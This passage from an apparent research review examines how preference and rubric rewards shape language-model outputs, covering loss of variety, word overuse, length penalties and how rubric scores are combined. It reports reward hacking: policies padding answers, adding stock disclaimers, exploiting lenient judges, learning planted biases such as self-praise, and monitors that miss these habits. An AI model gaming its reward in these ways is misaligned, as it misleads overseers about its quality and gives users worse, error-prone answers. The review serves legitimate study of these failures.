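Zhang, Yu and colleagues looked for the bias in real ratings using HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. For each standard deviation of difference in typicality, the odds that the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating rose by 42% or 47%, depending on which of two large models was used to measure typicality. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65.

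Equally correct answers can still differ in quality, however. A typical answer may also be clearer or better organised, and a rater who marks it as more helpful for those reasons is not biased. The paper's other test is weaker, because its pairs were not matched even for correctness. In that test, the preferred answer was the more typical one 54% to 62% of the time across four more datasets, one of which used GPT-4's judgments instead of people's.

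The estimates of α don't translate directly into a power, because the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the HelpSteer analysis used the average per token. For answers of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. At β = 0.1 that gives a power of about 1.06, whereas 0.57 on the total would give 6.7. A power of 1.06 would make a model slightly more predictable, but it would not make it produce the same joke five times. The effect is larger for short answers, with a power of about 1.3 at 20 tokens. Typicality bias is probably real, but these figures do not establish that it is the main cause of repetition.

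Measurements at different stages of training also point to other causes. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked versions of Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage, to write poems. They scored variety by how much the poems differed in meaning. The score was 45.4% for the original text predictor, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, the stage that used preferences. Supervised fine-tuning therefore removed more than half of the variety before preference training began, and DPO removed about half of the rest. Some of the original variety may have been worthless, since a pure text predictor often strays off topic.

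Other researchers attribute the loss of variety to a different stage of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the answers all meant the same thing. Users often want consistent answers to factual questions, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The same paper cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. A model can learn such a pattern from examples, whatever graders prefer. Fine-tuning also does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models were more varied than the data they were meant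 to match, and that supervised fine-tuning could correct both too much and too little variety.

Prompting can recover much of the missing variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked models for five answers with a probability for each. After DPO, this brought Tulu's variety back to about 30%, two thirds of the original level. The probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers, because a model that writes a list can avoid repeating itself. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, single requests scored 1.83, a plain list 2.93 and a list with probabilities 3.01. The probabilities made more of a difference for poems. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well. So preference training changes what a model writes by default more than what it can write, though a user who asks once sees only the default.

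### Overused words

Language models also became known for overusing particular words, such as "delve" and "intricate." Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated whether human feedback contributes to this in Meta's Llama. They identified words that became more common after training on human feedback, then imitated the rating process by asking people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. Participants systematically preferred the versions with them.

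Typicality bias does not explain this well. "Delve" is rare in most kinds of writing, and a preference for what the starting model already does should not make a rare word common. The raters may have taken the vocabulary as a sign of education, much as the teachers in Ellis Page's study gave higher marks to essays with longer words. The experiment shows that people have this preference, but it did not involve training a model on their choices, so it does not show how much of the overuse the preference causes. Juzek and Ward also point out that raters and users may expect different language. A word that raters like the first time can irritate users who see it in every answer.

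### A length penalty with side effects

Lamparth and colleagues ran their length-penalty experiment on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using GRPO and a recent Skywork reward model. The score was

reward model's score − λ × (tokens / 100)

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. They repeated each setting four times with different random seeds, for 600 steps each.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
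| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help the reader distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions in MMLU did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the fix had worked. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage.

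Lamparth and colleagues call such a shift from one bias to another "reward bias substitution". Here it probably happened because expressions of doubt add words and, as Fein and colleagues found, also lower the score. When length is penalised, dropping them can therefore raise the reward in two ways. This explains the small rise in confidence better than the much larger fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left the model less room to work out a fact before stating it. Separating these explanations would require a training run that penalised length but did not reward confidence.

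Answer length is also linked to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour agreement, although in their own training runs the policy's tendency to give in to users did not change reliably.

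### Why a fixed test set cannot detect the problem

Lamparth and colleagues sort repairs by two results: whether the true quality of the policy's answers changes, and whether some other surface bias moves.

| True quality | Other biases stay put | Another bias moves |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

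The length penalty belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. A contaminated success is easy to mistake for a clean one because the answers do improve, and the new bias may not appear until the next round of training. The same repair can belong in different cells depending on whether its developers measure the original bias with, say, human votes or an LLM judge's verdicts.

Developers usually test a repair on a fixed set of answers, checking whether the corrected reward model still picks the better answer and whether its scores still track length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test of this kind can reliably tell a successful repair from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the test set records the true quality of every answer.

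Suppose the starting model's answers vary in length, stated confidence and quality, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. Suppose also that the reward model adds 0.1 points per unit of length, and a repair removes this term. At β = 0.1, the formula for the optimum predicts that the repair will reduce average length by one unit. It also predicts that confidence and quality will each fall by the amount of their correlation with length, or rise if that correlation is negative. The table shows the effect of the same repair on four starting models.

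| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | Successful repair |
| −0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | Contaminated success |
| −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.2 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | Overcorrection |

The correlations in the first two columns describe each starting model's own answers. All four rows share the same reward model, the same repair and the same fixed test set of answers from other sources. Any score computed on that test set would therefore be identical across the rows, even though the results of training differ. In the third row, the starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident and better, so making answers shorter makes them more confident and worse.

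The proof shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common. In this simple example, a developer could also predict the problem by measuring correlations in the starting model's answers. Real reward models are less predictable, because their dependence on length can change as the policy moves away from where it started. As some practical evidence of the gap, Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison in which the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, a standard test, produced the weakest policy.

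They also prove that researchers can distinguish the outcomes if they compare the policies that result from the original and repaired reward models, and measure both true quality and the other biases. They recommend using the repaired model for best-of-n or a short training run, with at least two different starting models, and reporting changes in length, confidence and flattery. This comparison can rule out a shift only among the listed features, and true quality is hard to measure for advice or essays, which is why developers use reward models.

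None of the 30 published repairs in their survey meets this standard. Five lowered quality in at least one reported setting. Two of those five results come from Lamparth and colleagues' own retests, including one of the probe by Fein and colleagues, which helped in most cases. Another 12 studies found that the policy improved but did not track enough other biases to show that none had grown. The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's answers improved. None of the 30 studies measured the policy's stated confidence, which changed in the length-penalty experiment.

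### The case for rewarding style

These experiments treat style mostly as a distraction from quality. Lambert, however, argues that style is tied to the information it conveys, which suggests that a grader would be wrong to ignore it. A correct answer is of little use to a reader who cannot follow it, and order, emphasis and length all affect whether the reader can. Singhal and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they allow that longer answers may be more informative.

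The loss of variety can also look worse in experiments than in ordinary use. Researchers draw 16 answers to one prompt, but most users read only one. If the most typical good answer meets their needs, they lose nothing when the alternatives disappear. The loss does affect people who want several ideas, and readers who see what many users have produced with the same model.

This defence is strongest when the grader rewards style because it helps with the content. It is weaker for the reward models in the previous section, which had learned how often people like lists but not when they like them. The length penalty also shows that removing a style can damage content that depends on it. The practical question is whether a reward for structure can improve writing.

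Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *Align to Structure*, tried two such rewards on essays by Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The first was the average of a larger model's marks, from 0 to 5, for logical flow, organisation and balance. These marks correlated moderately (0.37 to 0.47) with teachers' marks on school essays. The second came from a classifier trained to distinguish human from machine writing, partly by how sentences and clauses relate to each other, such as whether one gives the cause of another or contrasts with it. Kim and colleagues gave extra credit to words that formed patterns more typical of human writing.

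GPT-4o compared essays on 1,000 prompts and generally chose those from models trained on structure over those from the starting model or a model trained with an ordinary reward model. The second reward worked best. Both rewards also helped the models summarise long US government reports, a task outside the training data. Overlap with the words of expert summaries rose from 53.2 to 55.5 with the first reward and 55.9 with the second, but only to 53.3 with ordinary preference training.

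The summaries are the better evidence because GPT-4o may be biased towards visible structure. Training also penalised essays shorter than the requested length, so some of the improvement could have come from writing more, as in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. The rival reward model was old, and no people judged the essays.

The first reward led to more connecting words, such as "therefore" and "moreover," and more section headings, including "Introduction," "Claim 1," "Claim 2" and "Conclusion." This format is close to the five-paragraph essay. The second reward increased patterns typical of human writing, which slowly declined under ordinary preference training. Rewarding structure therefore doesn't have to produce a template if the score reflects how ideas connect as well as layout. But Kim and colleagues did not measure how much the essays differed from one another, so the second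 reward may have produced a formula that is harder to see.

Better organisation did not guarantee better arguments. Two sample essays in the paper answer a prompt asking for a case against the claim that there is no universal right or wrong. The shorter one links its points with "for instance," "moreover" and "however," but its final paragraph concedes that "there may be no universal right or wrong perspective." The longer one presents John Stuart Mill as a leading relativist who recognised no objective standard of morality, although Mill is famous for defending one, the greatest happiness principle. A model this small would make such mistakes without any special training, and two samples cannot show whether the reward made them more frequent. But the three criteria in the first reward did not include whether an essay's claims were true.

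## What models learn when trained on rubrics

Kim and colleagues rewarded every essay for the same three qualities. Most newer rubric training gives each prompt its own criteria, so the score can depend on what a good answer to that prompt has to contain. The method has spread quickly, and the survey by Shan and Shao lists versions for agents, images and audio as well as text. Rubric-trained models do better on several kinds of test, including some with checkable answers. But in the most detailed study of side effects, answers grew to nearly three times their original length and contained more incorrect claims.

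### The case for rubric rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and had language models write a rubric for each from a reference answer. The rubrics average seven or eight items, which the model labels essential, important, optional or pitfall (a mistake to avoid). One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The essential items are applying the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Other items cover the steps of the calculation and the reason for correcting only part of the deficit at first. A confident, well-formatted answer with the wrong dose would fail an essential item.

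The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using GRPO with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The best rubric-trained version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, than a model trained on the judge's unguided marks from 1 to 10. It scored up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative gains. The researchers also trained and tested models on HealthBench prompts to compare several sources of the training score.

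| What the judge had when marking | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A machine-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A machine-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference answer or a rubric alone raised the score to about 32%, and a rubric made from a reference answer added about four points more. But HealthBench is marked with rubrics, so a policy that had only learned to cover many points would do well on it. Multiple-choice tests are better evidence because covering more points earns no credit. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *RISE-RL* that ordinary rubric training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 73.5% to 78.2% on MedQA, a medical test, and from 52.6% to 56.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Training the same model to imitate high-quality answers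 lowered its GPQA-Diamond score to 39.9%.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used 130,000 instructions from real users. For each instruction, a large model used answers of varying quality to list the ways an answer could fail, then turned the list into weighted yes-or-no questions. The large model then scored pairs of answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each question. Short programs helped score requirements that code could check, such as the number of commas. The researchers used DPO to train Qwen on the pairs whose scores differed most.

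| Source of the training preferences | FollowBench (all constraints met) | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval (length-corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 71.4 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Large model, no checklist | 70.3 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Skywork reward model | 69.5 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| Large model with checklist | 75.3 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

FollowBench and InFoBench test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two benchmarks test general helpfulness. Checklist training was the only method that improved on the starting model on every benchmark in the study, though training on the reward model did much better on AlpacaEval. The large model acted as judge in both the second and the last row, so its knowledge alone does not explain the gain. On FollowBench, checklist training helped most with constraints on content, raising the score from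 60.0 to 66.4, while training on the reward model lowered it to 52.8. The gain on content constraints is evidence against the idea that checklists teach only form.

In early runs, however, the policy sometimes wrote a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues suspected reward hacking. They added a maximum-weight item to every checklist to check whether the answer addressed the request directly, in a suitable tone and without excessive or off-topic information. The gains in the table therefore come from rubrics that already discouraged padding.

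The same is true of the strongest evidence from human readers. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues trained a model to write research plans, using ten-item rubrics that another model had drawn from published papers. Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours evaluating the results and preferred the trained model's plan to the starting model's for 70% of research goals. In early experiments the plans had become much longer. Goel and colleagues expected this, because a longer plan is likely to address more items and LLM judges tend to favour length. They penalised any final plan that exceeded a strict length limit. They also told the judge to reject an item if the relevant part of the plan was vague or poorly justified, or otherwise broke one of seven general guidelines.

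### When the judge gives credit too easily

Mahmoud and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on *Rubrics as Rewards*, studied two ways a rubric score can rise without a matching improvement in the answers. The judge may credit an answer for items it does not meet, or it may correctly apply a rubric that leaves out something important.

To study the first problem, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on medical prompts and on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed the panel that marked the answers again with the same rubrics. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of items in both subjects. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and it mostly erred by being too generous.

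Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the training judge now credited but had not credited at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited items that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly credited items

Suppose the judge newly credits an answer to the sleep question from the first section for a regular bedtime (3 points) and a quiet, dark room (2 points). If the answer mentions quiet but not darkness and the whole panel rejects the second item, the exploitation rate is 2 of the 5 newly credited points, or 40%.

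With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. In medicine, the rise under the weak judge was about as large for models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters as for the original with 7 billion.

These percentages describe new credits, so 65% does not mean that two thirds of the policy's score was false. If the rate rose only because easy improvements come first, leaving a larger share of mistakes among later credits, it should have risen in the strong judge's runs too. The policy's score on HealthBench, which a different model marked, is further evidence of a real loss. Under the weak judge, it rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and stayed close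 to that. Training with the weak judge therefore helped at first, but it continued after the benefit had stopped.

Mahmoud and colleagues used language models to classify 53,447 false credits by type. The sleep question shows how each type works.

| Type of error | Share of cases | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | "Keep the room quiet" earns credit for a quiet, dark room |
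| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | "Practise good sleep habits" earns credit for a regular bedtime |
| Accepting something related but different | 29.4% | "Avoid heavy meals late" earns credit for avoiding late caffeine |

The weak judge gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. In each type, an answer gets credit for coming near a point without making it. Training a policy on such credit does little to reward precision.

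The panel is not a perfect standard either. On a separate set of answers, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts, on a measure that weights passed and failed items equally. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is within the range of agreement between human experts. The weak judge was only a few points behind, at 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But those answers came from older GPT-4 models, whereas a policy trained against the weak judge has had time to learn that judge's particular mistakes.

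They also found a warning sign that can be measured without the panel. They showed the policy the rubric, had it write answers, and then measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. This probability should rise as the policy learns to write what the rubric asks for without seeing it. The probability correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and under the weak judge it stopped rising midway through training.

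The same experiment suggests why answers might become padded. The panel gave even the starting model 0.75 in medicine when the rubric was in its prompt. Without the rubric, the model trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38. The model could therefore meet most of the items when given them. During training it didn't have the rubric, and mentioning more things is an obvious way to meet more of the unseen items.

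### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

The second problem remained when Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge. On 500 medical prompts, a panel of judge models preferred the trained policy's answers 85.8% of the time when given the rubric, but preferred the starting model's answers 78.4% of the time without it. The judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table includes a second comparison, on HealthBench, which has rubrics written by doctors and was not used to train the policy.

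| Quality | Medical test prompts, before → after | HealthBench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 → 5.63 | 4.60 → 5.44 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 → 4.00 | 4.78 → 4.36 |
| Concision | 5.71 → 2.80 | 5.42 → 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 → 4.82 | 5.82 → 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 → 5.61 | 5.11 → 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 → 3.89 | 4.64 → 4.41 |

The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on the medical prompts, and from 2,067 to 3,444 on HealthBench. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, where judges without the rubric preferred the starting model in only 57% of the cases with a clear winner. Quality also fell less when the model was trained with a better judge. By GPT-5.4's ratings, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

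*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) divided rubrics into separate dimensions of quality and found that scores on some fell steadily while the total score rose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also reports that judges without a rubric prefer the model from before rubric training, and that combining the points differently can by itself change this result.

Rubric-free judging has its own bias here. Mahmoud and colleagues gave the judges a prompt that named the first five qualities in the table and instructed them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is sensible for medical answers, but it puts a policy that has learned to write long lists at a disadvantage. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models also penalise length even when the content is correct, and these judges may do the same. No doctors compared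 the whole answers, so we don't know how many patients or clinicians would share the judges' preference.

As training progressed, answers contained more factual claims and more incorrect ones. Among answers to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong was unrelated to the number of criteria met (−0.01). So the additional errors, which are still a problem for a patient who acts on one, seem to come mostly from answers saying more rather than from each claim being less reliable.

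### What the rubrics asked for

Mahmoud and colleagues think this happens because of what the rubrics reward. Rubric writers can easily list facts an answer should mention but can't list every way it might mislead. The team had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items and found that presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. On HealthBench, where the side effects were milder, the shares were 76.1% and 22.5%. The next table shows how often the policy met each kind of item before and after training with the strong judge.

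| Kind of item | Share of weight | Met before | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several things, such as three symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Uses a suitable style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Gives a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
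| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

Multiplying each change by its weight gives its contribution to the higher score. Specific facts account for nearly half of the gain. Disclaimers account for more than a fifth, although they carry only 8.4% of the weight. A policy can add "consult a healthcare provider" to almost any medical answer, whatever the question, which may be why this kind of item improved most.

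Presence criteria do test knowledge when they require specific facts. An answer can meet the item "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy" only by saying something true and relevant. However, these criteria don't penalize an answer for surrounding the right statement with ten others.

This part of the study is correlational. Presence criteria, length and incorrect claims rose together, but the researchers did not vary the balance of criteria to see whether length and incorrect claims changed with it. HealthBench differs from the main rubrics in other ways, including who wrote it. Each configuration was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could have affected the comparisons.

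Adding absence criteria may not help if they are badly written. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall items from their rubrics, the policy's HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that a language model struggles to predict which mistakes another model will make. The one pitfall in their bicarbonate example is an answer that "does not mention" the risks of correcting the acidity too fast. An answer avoids this pitfall by mentioning the risks, so the item works as another presence criterion.

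### Biases planted in the judge

In ordinary training, several biases operate at once and nobody knows exactly when the policy begins to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias to the reward themselves. One judge scored each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge checked only for a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 if it was present. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received the total, while the researchers could see the two scores separately.

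They ran eight experiments, with four features on each of two tasks: following instructions and answering medical questions. They dated the start of exploitation to the point where the bonus had clearly raised average scores and the feature had become common among top-scoring answers. They also measured how strongly each feature went with good answers during the first 60 steps, as an odds ratio:

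odds ratio = odds that a good answer has the feature / odds that a poor answer has it

A value above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often.

| Planted preference | Task | Odds ratio | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or reassuring closing | Medical | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| "Feel free" closing phrase | Medical | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Words such as "empower" | Instructions | 1.09 | Step 116 |
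| Rigid three-part format | Instructions | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Rigid three-part format | Medical | not reported | Not observed |
| Polite or reassuring closing | Instructions | not reported | Not observed |

Within each task, the policy exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Rewards for good work then also reinforce the feature, which gives the policy more chances to collect the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the last two runs the feature was too rare at the start. With 16 answers per prompt, a feature that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear in fewer than 2% of groups, and GRPO cannot reinforce a feature that never appears. The order barely depended on whether a feature was sensible. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule,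 but they suggest that a judge's bias is most dangerous when it favours something that good answers already do.

The three-part format also spread slowly after the policy had found it. It took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, even when the researchers doubled the bonus, while the "feel free" phrase went from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the model to use each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. A stock phrase is apparently much easier for a small model to learn than a strict structure. Training with Zhang and colleagues' reward models quickly increased a policy's use of lists and bold text, but those are looser habits that the model already had.

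Models that learned to exploit a planted bias became worse at following instructions. On IFBench, which tests this ability, the starting model scored 31.7. Rubric training without a planted bias raised the score to 33.3, but training with the format bias lowered it to 27.3, and training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 23.7. Because the researchers changed only the bonus, this is stronger evidence of cause than the correlations in Mahmoud and colleagues' study. The format bias may have lowered the score partly because its compulsory three-part structure broke instructions about layout.

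The bonus was very large relative to the rubric score, which could not exceed 1. A smaller bonus of 0.3 delayed the "feel free" habit from step 91 to step 133 but did not prevent it. Real biases may be smaller still, and the experiments used only one small policy.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether other models could detect the habits. Monitors that read small samples of answers from separate points in training flagged nothing in any of the three medical runs. An agent that compared early answers with late ones detected all six cases. A single medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks ordinary, and the formula becomes visible only across many answers. A judge with a rubric cannot detect this repetition because it marks one answer at a time.

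### Padding or a formula?

Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence for padding is much stronger than their evidence for formulaic writing. They measured length, claims and quality, but not how similar the answers were to one another. The rise in disclaimers is their best evidence of a formula, but it could also mean that more answers included an appropriate warning, in varied words.

Padding alone could make answers more alike. Suppose there are ten sound pieces of advice about sleep, and each answer includes three at random. Two answers will then share 30% of their advice on average. If each answer includes eight, they will share 80%. The model has lost no ideas and each answer is more complete, but a user who asks again will learn less from the second answer. A researcher who measured only the similarity between answers would see narrowing even if the model had not learned a template.

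Among these studies, only Hou and colleagues measured variety directly. Their method shows the model being trained the criteria it often misses, has it write new answers, and trains it on those that score above its usual average. They report that this made creative writing 5.8% more varied than ordinary rubric training did. Because the figure compares two forms of rubric training, it doesn't show whether either reduced the variety of the starting model. The new method also scored 71.0 on a creative-writing test, 6.0 points more than ordinary rubric training. That puts ordinary rubric training at about 65, the same as the starting model, even though it improved medical and science answers. A checklist may be less useful for stories because a story can meet every criterion and still be dull.

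The rubrics can be formulaic too. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) compared two sets of medical rubrics, one that a single model wrote unaided and one based on human rubrics and retrieved examples. The ratio of distinct words to total words was 35% lower in the unaided set. This ratio tends to fall as texts get longer, and the unaided rubrics were longer, so the figure probably overstates the difference. But if many prompts share nearly the same criteria, a model can learn one way of answering that satisfies most of those criteria.

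Rubric training can make answers shorter. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), the average rubric score on 81 validation prompts rose from 0.756 to 0.795, while the average answer length fell 33%, from 1,097 tokens to 733. The run lasted only 50 steps and stayed very close to the starting model, so the policy had much less opportunity to exploit the rubric than the policies in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

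## Changing the rubric to find what causes the padding

Researchers disagree about why rubric training pads answers. Mahmoud and colleagues point to missing criteria. Criteria for including something carry 90.2% of the weight, so many faults go unpenalized. Others blame additive scoring, which lets easy points make up for a missed essential, or the lack of a penalty for surplus sentences. These explanations call for different repairs, so developers can test them by changing one thing at a time. If answers improve when developers keep every criterion and change only how the verdicts are combined, missing criteria can't be the whole explanation.

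### Easy points and the missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues against additive scoring, in which meeting a criterion adds a fixed share of the total score, however hard the criterion is to meet. Reminding a patient to drink water can add as many points as deciding correctly whether to call an ambulance. A small model can produce the reminder almost every time but often gets the decision wrong, so reminders are the easiest way to raise its score.

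A rubric for grading advice to a patient with chest pain might have ten equally weighted criteria. Three concern the key decision: telling the patient to call an ambulance, explaining why, and saying what to do while waiting. The other seven are easy to meet, such as giving general advice on diet and exercise.

| Answer | Criteria met | Added up | Grouped | Zero without the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
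| A | The decision, its two companions and one easy item | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| B | Six easy items | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | All seven easy items | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

Adding up the judge's verdicts puts B ahead of A, even though B doesn't tell the patient to call an ambulance. In the "grouped" column, the three criteria about the decision count only if the answer meets all three, and the other seven count only if it meets all seven. That puts A ahead of B, but C still wins because the two groups' scores are added together. The last column uses a stricter rule from *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which sets the score to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. Giving the decision extra weight would also help, but it would have to count more than three times as much as any other item for A to beat B, and more than four times as much for A to beat C.

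Adding up scores can cause other problems. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) points out that criteria often depend on each other. A sum ignores this, so an answer could earn credit for the right dose of the wrong drug. According to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), even equally weighted criteria can have unequal effects, because a judge's scores for meeting and missing a criterion differ more for some criteria than for others.

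Before training anything, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* checked the incentive by editing the starting model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Grouping the same criteria removed the reward for merely naming an item, but at this stage deleting the key recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. Perhaps most groups were already incomplete and had no credit to lose.

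### Combining the same criteria differently

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured coverage, the score on HealthBench's own criteria for each question, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote and that were not used in training. One such criterion is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

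Their fix, ProRubric, uses a language model to sort each checklist into two to five groups and rewrite each group as a short description. Every description ends with a failure clause, which names a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. The table compares ProRubric with changes to other parts of the training. Scores for trained models are averages over three runs.

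| Training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Criteria added up | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Added up, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Added up, triple weight on critical items | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Added up, KL penalty with β = 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Added up, plus one criterion for appropriateness | 34.2 | 33.7 | 10,600 |
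| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric, KL penalty with β = 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is direct evidence that additive scoring contributes to the problem. But asking the judge for one overall mark, while still showing it the whole checklist, worked as well as ProRubric. The benefit therefore seems to come from no longer awarding marks for each item separately, rather than from the particular groups.

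The length control is not conclusive. Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly changed appropriateness, which the researchers take as evidence that length is not the cause. However, the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the starting model's, and every model in the table that scored above 45 wrote fewer than 5,000 characters. Length can't explain everything, though, because grouping the criteria led to longer and better answers than halving the limit did.

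Under additive scoring, a strong KL penalty restored most of the appropriateness, but mainly because it kept the policy from learning much. The effect of the scoring is clearer with a weaker penalty. At β = 0.01, additive scoring left appropriateness at 27.9, while ProRubric kept it at 48.0 and still achieved almost half of its usual gain in coverage.

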